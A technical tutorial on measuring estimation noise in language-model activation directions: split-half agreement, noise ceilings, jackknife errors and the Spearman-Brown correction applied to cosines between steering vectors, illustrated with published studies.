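# Split-half noise ceilings and attenuation correction for cosines between estimated activation directions

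## Estimated directions and why two estimates of one direction disagree

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of some thousands of numbers, called the *activation*. Researchers have found that properties such as sentiment, truthfulness and refusal correspond, at least roughly, to *directions* in activation space. Pushing the activation along one of these directions makes the model's output show more of the property.

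Researchers have to estimate a direction by running the model on a finite set of prompts and averaging the activations. They compare two estimated directions by the cosine of the angle between them. Each estimate still contains some error after averaging, and these errors lower the cosine, so two estimates of the same direction have a cosine below 1, sometimes far below. Psychologists had the same problem with test scores, and in 1904 Charles Spearman published a correction that carries over to cosines under certain conditions.

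Suppose a researcher puts a system prompt (a standing instruction ahead of the user's text) asking for formal language in front of fifty questions, and records the size and direction of the resulting shift in the model's activations. She also has a steering vector, a vector added to the activations while the model writes, which should have the same effect as the prompt. She built it from a separate set of fifty pairs of formal and casual sentences. The cosine between the shift and the steering vector is 0.6. The prompt and the vector may do different things inside the model, or they may do exactly the same thing and fifty prompts are too few to show it. It could also be that the true cosine is 0.8 and noise has reduced it by a quarter.

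The nearest published case is in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which studies steering methods that imitate the effect of a prompt. Some of these methods reproduced the activations under prompting quite faithfully, but the vectors they learned had low cosines with one another at the same layers. So a low cosine doesn't prove that the imitation failed, even when estimation noise isn't the cause. Noise still has to be ruled out before a low cosine can be interpreted.

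### From prompts to a cosine

Write $h(x) \in \mathbb{R}^d$ for the activation at one chosen layer and token position when the model reads the prompt $x$. The number of coordinates, $d$, is the model's width. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, works with Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers and $d = 4096$, and records the output of layer 13. His prompts come in contrast pairs: one multiple-choice question, twice, with a different answer attached each time. In a dataset on short-sightedness the question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, and one copy ends with the letter of the impatient answer, the other with the letter of the patient one. Pair $i$ gives two activations and a difference,

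$$\Delta_i = h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-),$$

and the average over $n$ pairs is the *difference in means*:

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i = \bar h^+ - \bar h^-.$$

The shift under a system prompt has the same form, where $x_i^+$ is a question with the system prompt in front and $x_i^-$ is the same question without it.

To steer, Braun adds $\lambda \hat v$ to the activation at every step of generation, and the multiplier $\lambda$ sets the strength. Since the strength is a separate choice, only the orientation of $\hat v$ counts as the direction. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, divide the vector by its length from the start. The *cosine* ignores length as well:

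$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees.

### An estimate is a direction plus an error

Suppose the $n$ pairs are an independent sample from a larger population of pairs, any of which the researcher might equally well have written. Let $v$ be the average difference over that whole population. Then

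$$\hat v = v + e, \qquad \mathbb{E}[e] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|e\|^2 = N = \frac{S}{n},$$

where $S = \mathbb{E}\|\Delta_i - v\|^2$ is the variance of a single pair's difference, summed over all $d$ coordinates. Twice as many pairs halve $N$.

The "true direction" $v$ is only the direction that unlimited prompts of this kind would give. If all the formal sentences are also longer, the effect of length is part of $v$, and more prompts of the same kind will not remove it. Pairing does reduce $S$, because whatever the two prompts of a pair have in common (the topic, say) cancels in $\Delta_i$. There is no such cancellation in Varshney (2026), *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, which contrasts $n$ harmful prompts with $n$ unrelated harmless ones. The paper assumes that every coordinate has the same variance $\sigma^2$ within each class, so $S = 2d\sigma^2$ in the notation used here.

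To see how the error affects the cosine, let $d = 4096$ and $v = (1, 0, 0, \ldots, 0)$, and suppose each coordinate of the estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. Each error is small compared with 1, but its expected square is 1/4096, and there are 4,096 of them. The expected squared length of the whole error is therefore 1, the same as the squared length of $v$.

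Two such estimates, $a$ and $b$, with independent errors, have an inner product of about 1, nearly all of it from the first coordinate. Each of the other 4,095 coordinates contributes the product of two small numbers with independent signs, so these products mostly cancel, and their sum is typically within a couple of hundredths of zero. The squared length of $a$ is a sum of squares, which can't cancel because they are never negative. The 4,095 small squares add up to about 1, on top of the 1 that comes from $v$, so the squared length is about 2. The same is true of $b$, so the cosine between them is about $1/(\sqrt 2 \cdot \sqrt 2) = 0.5$. The two estimates are therefore about 60 degrees apart, even though they estimate the same vector and no coordinate is off by more than a few hundredths.

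This outcome is dependable because there are thousands of dimensions. If an error of the same total size were confined to two dimensions, the inner product would vary around its mean by more than the mean itself, and a single cosine could take almost any value.

In general,

$$a \cdot b = \|v\|^2 + v \cdot e_a + v \cdot e_b + e_a \cdot e_b ,$$

and the last three terms average to zero if the errors are independent. Each squared length has the expected value $\|v\|^2 + N$. Hence

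$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(a,b)] \approx \frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2 + N} = \frac{1}{1 + N/\|v\|^2}.$$

With $v$ of length 1, the formula gives:

| $N$ as a multiple of $\|v\|^2$ | Expected inner product | Expected squared length of each estimate | Expected cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 25° |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 60° |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 0.09 | 85° |

In high dimensions the error is nearly at right angles to $v$, so the squared length of the estimate is roughly the squared length of the true difference plus that of the error. In Varshney's simulations with $d = 2048$ and 256 prompts per class, the error has a length of 4 (in units of $\sigma$). A true difference of length 3 gave an estimate of length 5.00, and one of length 0.5 gave an estimate of length 4.03, so a sixfold difference in true length changed the estimated length by only about a quarter. By the formula, two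 independent estimates of the first difference would have a cosine of 9/25, or 0.36, and two of the second would have a cosine of about 0.015. The length of an estimated direction is therefore a poor guide to how reliable its orientation is.

The formula is approximate because it uses a ratio of averages in place of an average of ratios. Varshney tested it in eleven simulated settings and found an error of at most 0.0015. In the same simulations, individual cosines varied more in fewer dimensions. In 2,304 dimensions, with $N$ at 4.5 times $\|v\|^2$, the cosines averaged 0.18 with a spread of 0.02. In 64 dimensions at a similar noise level, they averaged 0.16 with a spread of 0.12.

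These simulations spread the error evenly over all coordinates, but real activations do not. The uneven error has little effect on the expected cosine, which depends on the total $S$ and not on how $S$ is divided among the coordinates. However, the cosine's spread grows when most of the variance lies in a few directions. On real activations from the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Varshney's formula predicted the measured agreement to within 0.0008 at six depths. This is a weak test of the formula, because all of those cosines lay between 0.978 and 0.994, where large prediction errors are unlikely.

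Other data are much noisier. Said and colleagues estimated a sentiment direction from pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba, and compared estimates from separate groups of 28 and 32 pairs. At the final token, average agreement ranged from 0.870 for the best English result to 0.101 for the worst Yoruba one. Solving the formula for $N$ gives about $0.15\|v\|^2$ for the English result and $8.9\|v\|^2$ for the Yoruba one, so the table above covers roughly the range found in practice.

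All of this needs the two errors to be independent, and it's easy to lose that without noticing. Braun asked how many pairs make a stable steering vector. For each of 36 datasets he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew smaller subsets and took the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. For most datasets it exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. But the subsets came out of the same 500 pairs, so part of the reference's error is also the subset's error. Under the additive model the expected cosine between a subset of $m$ pairs and the full 500 is

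$$\sqrt{\frac{\|v\|^2 + S/500}{\|v\|^2 + S/m}}.$$

When $v$ is zero, there is no direction to find, but the estimate from 100 pairs still has a cosine of $\sqrt{100/500}$, or 0.45, with the reference. For a dataset that just reaches 0.9 at 100 pairs, the expression gives an $S$ of about 31 times $\|v\|^2$. Estimates from two separate sets of 100 pairs would have a cosine of only about 0.76.

If the prompts in the invented example were as noisy as that dataset, two estimates of the same direction from fifty pairs each would have an expected cosine of 0.62. The researcher's cosine of 0.6 would then be very close to what identical directions would produce.

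### Chance level and ceiling

A cosine between estimated directions needs two reference values, and papers more often give the less useful one.

The *chance level* is the cosine that unrelated directions would give. For random vectors with no preferred orientation (isotropic vectors), the cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compares steering vectors from images with steering vectors from sentences in three models, where this standard deviation is between 0.014 and 0.018. It counts a cosine as above the baseline when it exceeds two standard deviations. Almost any cosine looks large by that standard. With $d = 4096$, the 0.6 of the invented case lies 38 standard deviations from zero. That rules out two unrelated isotropic directions, a possibility the researcher presumably didn't believe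 in, but it has no bearing on whether the directions are the same.

$1/\sqrt d$ is too low even as a chance level. Activations are anisotropic (they crowd into part of the space), so two random activations can have a clearly positive cosine. A difference in means removes the offset that all activations share, but activations still vary much more along some directions than others, which widens the spread of cosines between unrelated estimates. Cosines between the estimated directions of clearly unrelated concepts would make a safer baseline.

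The other reference value is the *noise ceiling*: the cosine one expects from estimation noise alone when the two underlying directions are identical. It is an expected value and not a strict bound, so a pair of estimates can land above it by luck. (Varshney calls the same quantity a noise floor, since a cosine has to be compared with it from above or below before it counts as evidence of anything.)

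Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, compared their cosines with a noise ceiling. They told models that missing a case of diabetes was some number of times worse than a false alarm, or that a false alarm was worse than a missed case. They then estimated one direction for the change from a missed case being 2 times worse to 20 times worse, and another for the same change with false alarms. If a model represented which mistake was worse, these directions should be roughly opposite. In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine stayed close to the ceiling through the first 30 layers, which suggests that those layers represented the larger number but not which mistake it applied to. In later layers it fell to around 0.8. Without the ceiling, we couldn't tell whether the early layers' cosines were below 1 because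 the directions differed or because the estimates were noisy.

Very high cosines need a ceiling too. Varshney discusses a published cosine of 0.996 between the refusal direction of a model and that of its quantized copy (the same model with its weights rounded to fewer bits). The publication doesn't report how many prompts were used, so we can't tell whether this cosine is above or below its ceiling, which we would need to know to judge whether the direction survived quantization. On the model that Varshney measured, two independent estimates from 256 prompts per class have a cosine of up to 0.994 when sampling is the only source of disagreement, and the ceiling rises above 0.996 with more prompts.

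Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors from the same 250 samples with seven prompt styles and found cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 across styles. They note that with only 5 to 30 samples, vectors for a single style vary so much that they hide real differences between styles. With 200 to 500 samples, repeated estimates have cosines above 0.99. Samples that large from a dataset of 1,000 overlap, so 0.99 probably overstates how well independent estimates would agree. For a dataset as noisy as the one in the calculation above, vectors from independent sets of 250 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.89. Against that ceiling, two styles with a cosine of 0.86 may hardly differ, but two with a cosine of 0.07 clearly do.

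In practice $v$ is unknown, so researchers cannot compute $N/\|v\|^2$ directly. They can, however, split the prompts for one direction into two disjoint halves, estimate the direction from each half, and take the cosine between the two estimates. The average of this cosine over many random splits is the *split-half agreement*.

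## Split-half agreement: how it is measured and what determines it

Measuring split-half agreement takes no data beyond the prompts that the researcher already has. The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose the unit to split. It can be the single contrast pair, or a group of pairs that belong together, such as all the pairs on one topic. All the prompts of a unit go into the same half.
2. Divide the units at random into two halves.
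3. Estimate the direction in each half from that half's prompts alone. If the estimate needs a baseline average or a rescaling of the activations, compute that within the half as well.
4. Take the cosine between the two estimates and keep its sign. Absolute values would average above zero even for pure noise.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random divisions.
6. Average the cosines. The average is $r$.

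Said and colleagues follow these steps closely. Their unit is the topic, and their 100 pairs per language cover 25 topics with four pairs each. They use ten topics only to choose a layer for each model. They take the layer with the highest agreement on those topics, as long as the sentiment direction there has an absolute cosine below 0.15 with a direction for message length. They report agreement on the other fifteen topics, over 100 random divisions into groups of seven and eight. If they had chosen the layer and measured its agreement on the same topics, they would have tended to pick a layer where the noise happened to be small, and $r$ would have been too high.

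### More splits do not add data

A hundred splits give a hundred cosines, but these are not a hundred independent measurements, because every split reuses the same $n$ pairs. Call the two half-sample estimates $a$ and $b$. Over all possible splits into equal halves, any two different pairs land on opposite sides equally often. The average inner product between the halves is therefore

$$\overline{a \cdot b} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j ,$$

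which is the average inner product between two different pairs in the dataset. The cosine also involves the lengths of $a$ and $b$, but those vary little in high dimensions. So the average over splits settles at a number that the $n$ pairs fix completely. More splits bring the researcher closer to that number. They don't bring her closer to the number that a fresh set of prompts would give.

Varshney allows for this when testing whether quantization rotated a direction, by setting the margin at twice the spread of the cosines over 200 splits. The standard error of their mean would be about fourteen times smaller than the spread, but it would be valid only if the splits were independent.

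To find out how much $r$ depends on the choice of prompts, one can leave out one unit at a time and recompute it. This method is called the jackknife. With $m$ units, and $r_{(-j)}$ for the agreement without unit $j$, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(r) = \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(r_{(-j)} - \bar r_{(\cdot)}\right)^2},$$

where $\bar r_{(\cdot)}$ is the average of the $m$ recomputed values. Said and colleagues apply it to their fifteen topics. For the best English result, 0.870, the 95% interval runs from 0.827 to 0.914. For the worst Yoruba result, 0.101, it runs from −0.100 to 0.302, so those fifteen topics can't tell us whether there is a reproducible direction at all. In simulated data, intervals of this kind covered the true value between 93.3% and 99.7% of the time.

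These intervals hold the layer fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty that comes from choosing it. In the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, with activations averaged over all tokens, the English direction had an agreement of 0.473. Said and colleagues then divided the same 25 topics between layer selection and measurement in twenty different ways. The 0.473 was the lowest of the twenty results, and the median was 0.717.

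### The expected value of r

Let $V = \|v\|^2$ be the squared length of the true difference. If the units are independent, the formula for the expected cosine of two independent estimates applies to the two halves. A half contains only $n/2$ pairs, so its error has an expected squared length of $2N$ instead of $N = S/n$, and

$$r \approx \frac{V}{V + 2N} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{2}{n}\cdot\dfrac{S}{V}} .$$

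Only two quantities matter here: the number of pairs, and the ratio $S/V$, which compares the noise in a single pair with the signal. Solving for $n$ gives the number of pairs that a given agreement requires:

$$n \approx 2\,\frac{S}{V}\cdot\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

Reaching an agreement of 0.5 takes $2S/V$ pairs, 0.9 takes $18S/V$, and 0.99 takes $198S/V$. If $V$ is zero, the expected agreement is zero for any number of pairs.

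*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) provides data for checking this formula at several sample sizes. They estimated directions for 1,036 contrasts, such as honesty against deception, in three families of models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. A language model wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each contrast. With 8 stories per side, two independently extracted vectors had a typical cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. The expected cosine between two estimates from $m$ stories per side is $V/(V + S/m)$, so these values imply that $S$ is 9 to 12.5 times $V$. The formula then predicts a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 at 128 stories per side, which matches the measured range.

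For larger sets they kept each story with its counterpart, which the language model had written from the same premise. In the small samples they had drawn the two sides independently, so the premises did not cancel. Vectors from disjoint sets of 250 matched pairs had median cosines of 0.988 to 0.990, so $S$ is only 2.5 to 3 times $V$. The formula then predicts 0.994 to 0.995 for sets of 500, and the measured values again agree. Matching cut the noise to roughly a quarter, the same effect as using four times as many stories.

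### Varshney's formula and measurements

Varshney writes the same result in different symbols, for $n$ harmful and $n$ harmless prompts. In that design $S = 2d\sigma^2$, so $2N$ comes to $4d\sigma^2/n$, and $V$ is $\delta^2$, the squared distance between the two class means. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2 + 4d\sigma^2/n} = \frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\delta}{\sigma}.$$

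Here $\rho$ is the distance between the class means, measured in standard deviations of a single coordinate. The number of prompts, the width of the model and the separation of the classes affect the agreement only through $\kappa$. For example, Varshney simulated 512 prompts per class with $\rho = 10$ and 2,048 prompts per class with $\rho = 5$, both in 4,096 dimensions, so $\kappa = 12.5$ in each case. The formula predicts an agreement of 0.7576 for both, and the simulated averages were 0.7579 and 0.7577.

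Varshney's main complaint about earlier work is that nobody reported $\rho$, without which the formula is no use. Someone who had to guess might try 1. With 256 prompts per class and 1,536 dimensions, that guess gives $\kappa = 1/6$ and an expected agreement of 0.04. The measured values for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has that width, are very different:

| Layer | $\rho$ | $\rho/\sqrt d$ | $\kappa$ | Agreement by the formula | Agreement measured |
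|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.29 | 0.875 | 196.0 | 0.9800 | 0.9808 |
| 8 | 33.54 | 0.856 | 187.5 | 0.9791 | 0.9799 |
| 12 | 32.87 | 0.839 | 180.1 | 0.9783 | 0.9790 |
| 16 | 61.33 | 1.565 | 627.0 | 0.9937 | 0.9939 |
| 20 | 59.02 | 1.506 | 580.6 | 0.9932 | 0.9935 |
| 24 | 56.11 | 1.432 | 524.8 | 0.9924 | 0.9928 |

For layer 12, $n/d = 256/1536 = 1/6$, so $\kappa = 32.87^2/6 = 1080.4/6 = 180.1$. Then $4/\kappa = 0.0222$, and $1/1.0222 = 0.978$. The last two columns show Varshney's "noise floor", which is called the ceiling here.

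A researcher can also use the formula to get $r$ without splitting the sample, by estimating $\rho$ from all of it. Because the error lengthens the estimated distance between the class means, Varshney first subtracts the error's expected squared length, $2d\sigma^2/n$, from the squared distance. At layer 16 this changes $\rho$ only from 61.43 to 61.33. The correction matters far more when the classes hardly differ. In the simulation where the true $\rho$ was 0.5, it lowered the average estimate from 4.03 to 0.44, but in 31% of the runs the subtraction gave a negative number, which Varshney replaced with zero.

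Using $\rho$ from another model is risky because $\rho$ may depend on width. If each coordinate separates the classes equally well, the total separation $\rho$ grows with the square root of the width, which is why the table also lists $\rho/\sqrt d$. For 100 prompts per class in a model with 4,096 dimensions, layer 16's $\rho$ of 61.33 gives an agreement of 0.958, while its per-coordinate value of 1.565 gives 0.984. Measurements at a single width are not enough to determine which estimate is right.

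A loading error left many of Varshney's harmless prompts asking the model to summarise or edit a missing passage. Varshney expected this mix of prompts to add noise and lower $\rho$. After the repair, $\rho$ rose at the three later layers but fell at the three earlier ones, for example from 40.9 to 34.3 at layer 4. Perhaps the missing passages had made the harmless prompts differ consistently from the harmful ones, and that difference had become part of $v$.

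### Why agreement is near 1 in one study and near 0.1 in another

The results of Said and colleagues cover almost the whole range. With activations from the final token, they found:

| Model | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.852 | 0.703 | 0.101 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.870 | 0.762 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.804 | 0.598 | 0.185 |
| AfroLlama V1 | 0.737 | 0.589 | 0.329 |

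The most obvious difference from Varshney's study is sample size, with about 30 pairs in each half compared with Varshney's 128 prompts of each class. To see how much of the gap this explains, we can use the formula to calculate $S/V$ for each study, and then the agreement each would have with 128 pairs per half.

| Data | $S/V$ | Agreement reported | Agreement expected with 128 per half |
|---|---|---|---|
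| Varshney, harmful and harmless prompts | 0.8 to 2.8 | 0.978 to 0.994 | the same |
| Said and colleagues, English | 4.5 to 11 | 0.737 to 0.870 | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| Said and colleagues, Hausa | 9 to 21 | 0.589 to 0.762 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Said and colleagues, Yoruba | 45 to 270 | 0.101 to 0.399 | 0.32 to 0.74 |

The last column assumes the extra pairs would cover new topics, at four pairs per topic as before. More pairs on the old fifteen topics would help less. By this estimate, sample size explains most of the gap between the English results and Varshney's, but only part of the gap for Yoruba.

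Agreement also depends on which classes are contrasted. Varshney's harmful prompts come from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, so the two classes may differ in subject, wording and format as well as in harmfulness. All the consistent differences count towards $V$. Said and colleagues compare pleased and annoyed messages about the same topic, which differ much less, so their signal is smaller but easier to interpret.

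Scherbakov and colleagues found a similar pattern among their 1,036 contrasts, with agreement tending to be lower when the words on the two sides were more similar. A simple measure of word overlap, computed without running the models, had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with the measured agreement. Truthfulness against lying and loyalty against betrayal were among the slowest 5% of contrasts to converge in every model. The order of the contrasts was nearly the same from model to model, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96. Noise in a direction thus seems to depend more on the contrast than on which of these three models it comes from.

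Vocabulary can't explain the order English, Hausa, Yoruba so easily, since the design is the same for all three languages. That order held in all 77 complete comparisons that Said and colleagues made with the final token. It follows the number of tokens the models split a word into, about 1.1 in English and 2.6 to 2.9 in Yoruba. But the languages also differ in how much training text the models saw. Three languages are too few to separate the causes, and Said and colleagues make no causal claim.

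Braun's 36 datasets show how much $S/V$ varies within one model and one prompt format. As he added pairs, the cosine with the 500-pair reference rose faster in datasets where steering worked well than where it worked badly. But these cosines are not split-half agreements, because the reference was computed from data that includes the subsets.

Braun's length measurements give estimates of split-half agreement that avoid the overlap. He divided the length of each difference $\Delta_i$ by the length of the steering vector. This ratio averaged about 2 for the most steerable datasets and more than 4 for the least steerable. The expected squared length of a single difference is $V + S$, while the squared length of an average over 500 pairs is close to $V$. A ratio of 2 therefore means that $S$ is about $3V$, and a ratio of 4 means that it is about $15V$. With the 250 pairs that Braun normally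 used, split-half agreement would be about 0.98 in the most steerable datasets and at most about 0.89 in the least steerable. The ratio takes almost no computation, so it is a useful first check on a new dataset.

### The estimator changes the agreement

Many researchers use the weights of a linear probe, a classifier trained to separate the two sets of activations, as the direction instead of a difference in means. Said and colleagues compared the two methods on the same layers and the same twenty divisions of the topics. They trained a logistic-regression probe on each half and converted its weights back to the original activation coordinates before taking the cosine. The difference in means had higher agreement in all 23 usable combinations of model, language and token position, and the 95% interval for the gap excluded zero in seventeen of them. For English in Gemma 4 E2B, the agreement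 was 0.858 for the means and 0.516 for the probe weights. For Hausa in the 12B model, it was 0.609 for the means and 0.148 for the probe weights.

A plausible reason is that each half has only about 60 messages, in a space with far more dimensions. Many different weight vectors can then separate the two classes, and the one that training finds depends heavily on the few messages near the boundary, whereas a difference in means gives every message the same influence. The comparison does favour the means somewhat, because Said and colleagues chose the layers based on how well the mean differences agreed, and they tried only one strength of regularisation (the penalty that keeps a probe's weights small). The result therefore doesn't show that probe weights are always less stable, but a researcher who uses them cannot take her ceiling from the difference in means.

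Split-half agreement also varied with token position. It was higher at the final token than for the average over all tokens in every English and Hausa comparison, by 0.07 to 0.33. For Yoruba, it was higher in some comparisons and lower in others.

### The choice of unit decides what counts as noise

The split-half agreement for a set of prompts depends on how the researcher splits them. Differences between topics count as noise if the two halves contain different topics, but if every topic appears in both halves, the effect of those particular topics counts as signal because both halves share it.

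Suppose a dataset has several pairs per topic and $V = 1$, and that the choice of topics and the choice of pairs within topics each contribute 0.5 to $N$, the squared error of the full average. If the researcher splits by topic, both contributions double in each half, and $r = 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33$. If she instead splits each topic's pairs evenly between the halves, both estimates share the topic error of 0.5, which adds to their inner product just as the signal does. Only the pair error doubles, so $r = 1.5/(1.5 + 1) = 0.60$. The value of 0.33 is right for a claim about pleased and annoyed messages in general, while 0.60 is right only for a claim about these particular topics.

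Liu and colleagues split by patient so that no patient contributes to both halves. Said and colleagues would have needed a further split by author, but incomplete records of who wrote what ruled it out. Three authors per language wrote the messages, each on a separate block of topics. A random division of the topics will usually put topics from each author in both halves, so an author's style can count as part of the sentiment direction.

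Agreement can also be measured between training runs that differ only in random seed, which sets the starting point of the training, but this can greatly overstate how well a direction reproduces across people. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, used the choices of 941 users to fit a direction that predicts which of two responses people prefer. The fitted directions had a cosine of 0.9999 when only the seed changed, 0.865 when a different part of the data was used for training, and 0.372 when the direction was fitted separately to each half of the users.

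The 0.9999 shows only that the fitting procedure gives the same answer on the same data. After 1,500 training steps, before the fit had converged, this agreement was only 0.82. The 0.865 understates sampling noise because each training set takes about 60% of the data, so any two overlap heavily. In the additive model, that overlap alone would raise an agreement of 0.37 to roughly 0.8. The same users also appear in both training sets, so their personal tastes don't fully count as noise. The 0.372 is the right figure for judging whether a new group of users would give the same direction.

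Synthetic prompts raise the same problem with the model that writes them. Scherbakov and colleagues used five languages, ten genres and two generating models, and compared a direction estimated from one group of stories with the direction from all the others:

| What differs between the two sets of stories | Median cosine |
|---|---|
| Only the random choice of stories (500 per side in each half) | 0.994 to 0.995 |
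| Language | 0.947 to 0.959 |
| Genre | 0.914 to 0.920 |
| Generating model | 0.865 to 0.873 |

Some groups are small (a single genre has 100 stories per side), but at the noise level calculated earlier, this would lower the cosine only to about 0.98. Most of the drop comes from real differences between the groups. Eldagla and colleagues saw a larger effect when they had two models write contrasting texts for six concepts from identical instructions. Split-half agreement within one model's texts was 0.85 to 0.99. The average cosine between the two models was 0.667, and for the concept of repetition it was −0.248, so those two directions were weakly opposed. Splitting one model's texts cannot reveal differences between models, since both halves come from the same model.

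Wording has the same effect. Braun found that when an instruction for or against the behaviour precedes each question, ten pairs are enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the reference in most datasets. Presumably the shared instruction shifts the activation in much the same way in every pair. Yet the vectors from the instruction alone and from the instruction plus five examples had a cosine of only 0.32 to 0.44 with each other.

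The researcher with the system prompt for formal language is in the same position. She uses one system prompt for all fifty questions, so splitting the questions will probably give high agreement. That agreement reflects how much the shift depends on the questions. To draw conclusions about requests for formal language in general, she needs several wordings of the request and must keep all the prompts with one wording in the same half.

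## Which number is the ceiling: half sample, full sample or true direction

The researcher with the formality prompt found a cosine of 0.6 between the shift under the prompt and the steering vector. Suppose the split-half agreement of each direction is also 0.6. If the two directions were the same, their cosine should be about 0.75, because she estimated each from all fifty pairs, and those estimates are less noisy than the ones from halves of 25 pairs. So a cosine equal to the split-half agreement doesn't show that the directions are the same.

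### From half the prompts to all of them

As before, $V$ is the squared length of the true difference and $N$ the expected squared length of the full sample's error, which doubles in a half:

$$r \approx \frac{V}{V+2N}, \qquad R = \frac{V}{V+N}.$$

$R$ is the *reliability*: the share of an estimated direction's squared length that is signal when the researcher uses all her prompts. To get it from $r$, solve the left-hand expression for the noise, which gives $N/V = (1-r)/(2r)$, and insert the result on the right:

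$$R = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-r}{2r}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

This is the *Spearman-Brown formula* for doubling a sample. Charles Spearman and William Brown published it independently in 1910, to predict how much more reliable a mental test becomes when it has more questions. For a sample $k$ times as large, the formula is

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}.$$

The doubling formula also follows from the geometry of a single split. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two half-sample estimates, so that $\hat v = (a+b)/2$. Their errors are independent, so $a \cdot b$ equals $V$ on average. If both halves have squared length $L^2$, then $a \cdot b = rL^2$ and $\|\hat v\|^2 = L^2(1+r)/2$. Dividing $a \cdot b$, the estimate of $V$, by $\|\hat v\|^2$ gives $2r/(1+r)$.

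Both derivations require halves of equal size and equal noise, but small departures cause little error. Said and colleagues split fifteen topics into seven and eight, which under the additive model makes $R$ too low by less than 0.001. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* uses a more uneven split, correlating the response to one of each image's three presentations with the average of the other two. If noise and signal have equal variance in a single presentation, the doubling formula gives 0.73 for data whose reliability is 0.75.

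### One agreement, several limits

Now take two full estimates, $a = v_A + e_A$ and $b = v_B + e_B$, from separate prompts. Let $v_A$ and $v_B$ point the same way, though they may differ in length. As with two estimates of one vector, the inner product averages $\|v_A\|\,\|v_B\|$ and each squared length averages $V + N$, with separate values for each estimate. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(a,b)] \approx \sqrt{\frac{V_A}{V_A+N_A}}\,\sqrt{\frac{V_B}{V_B+N_B}} = \sqrt{R_A R_B}.$$

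Each estimate multiplies the cosine by the square root of its own reliability, at the sample size it actually used. A half-sample estimate has reliability $r$, and a direction without noise has reliability 1. Filling in these values gives the expected cosine for each kind of comparison when the underlying directions are identical:

| Comparison | Expected cosine | $r = 0.2$ | $r = 0.6$ | $r = 0.9$ |
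|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Two half-sample estimates | $r$ | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.900 |
| (b) Two full-sample estimates of equal quality | $R$ | 0.333 | 0.750 | 0.947 |
| (c) A full-sample estimate and a noise-free direction | $\sqrt R$ | 0.577 | 0.866 | 0.973 |
| (d) A full-sample estimate and another whose own split-half agreement is 0.9 | $\sqrt{R_A R_B}$ | 0.562 | 0.843 | 0.947 |

In the middle column, a full-sample estimate lies 30 degrees from the true direction. Two such estimates lie 41 degrees apart because their errors point in unrelated directions.

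The middle column also fits a published case. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measures how irrelevant text in the prompt changes a model's accuracy on each question of a test, using 20 trials with the text and 20 without. It then correlates these changes between models to see whether the text affects them on the same questions. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the split-half correlation of the changes was at least 0.60 for every model. Full-sample reliability was therefore at least 0.75, so noise could shrink a correlation between two models by at most a quarter. A true correlation of 0.30 would have appeared as 0.22 or more. The observed correlations were near zero, so noise alone can't explain them.

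Said and colleagues use limit (d), which applies to directions of unequal quality, as a reference value when they compare sentiment directions from native and translated texts. They stress that it's neither a strict upper bound nor a test of equivalence. The limit can be quite low. In the smallest Gemma model, the final-token agreements for English and Yoruba correspond to reliabilities of 0.92 and 0.18. If both reliabilities applied at the same layer, an identical sentiment direction in the two languages would show a cosine of only about 0.41. In the next larger model, where the Yoruba estimate was more reliable, the cosine would be about 0.73.

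The two directions may also come from different numbers of prompts. Suppose one direction, estimated from fifty pairs, has a split-half cosine of $r = 0.6$, and the other is estimated from 200 pairs of the same kind. The larger sample is eight times the size of a 25-pair half, so its reliability is $8 \times 0.6/(1 + 7 \times 0.6) = 0.92$. The full fifty-pair sample has a reliability of 0.75, so the expected cosine between the two estimates is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.92} = 0.83$.

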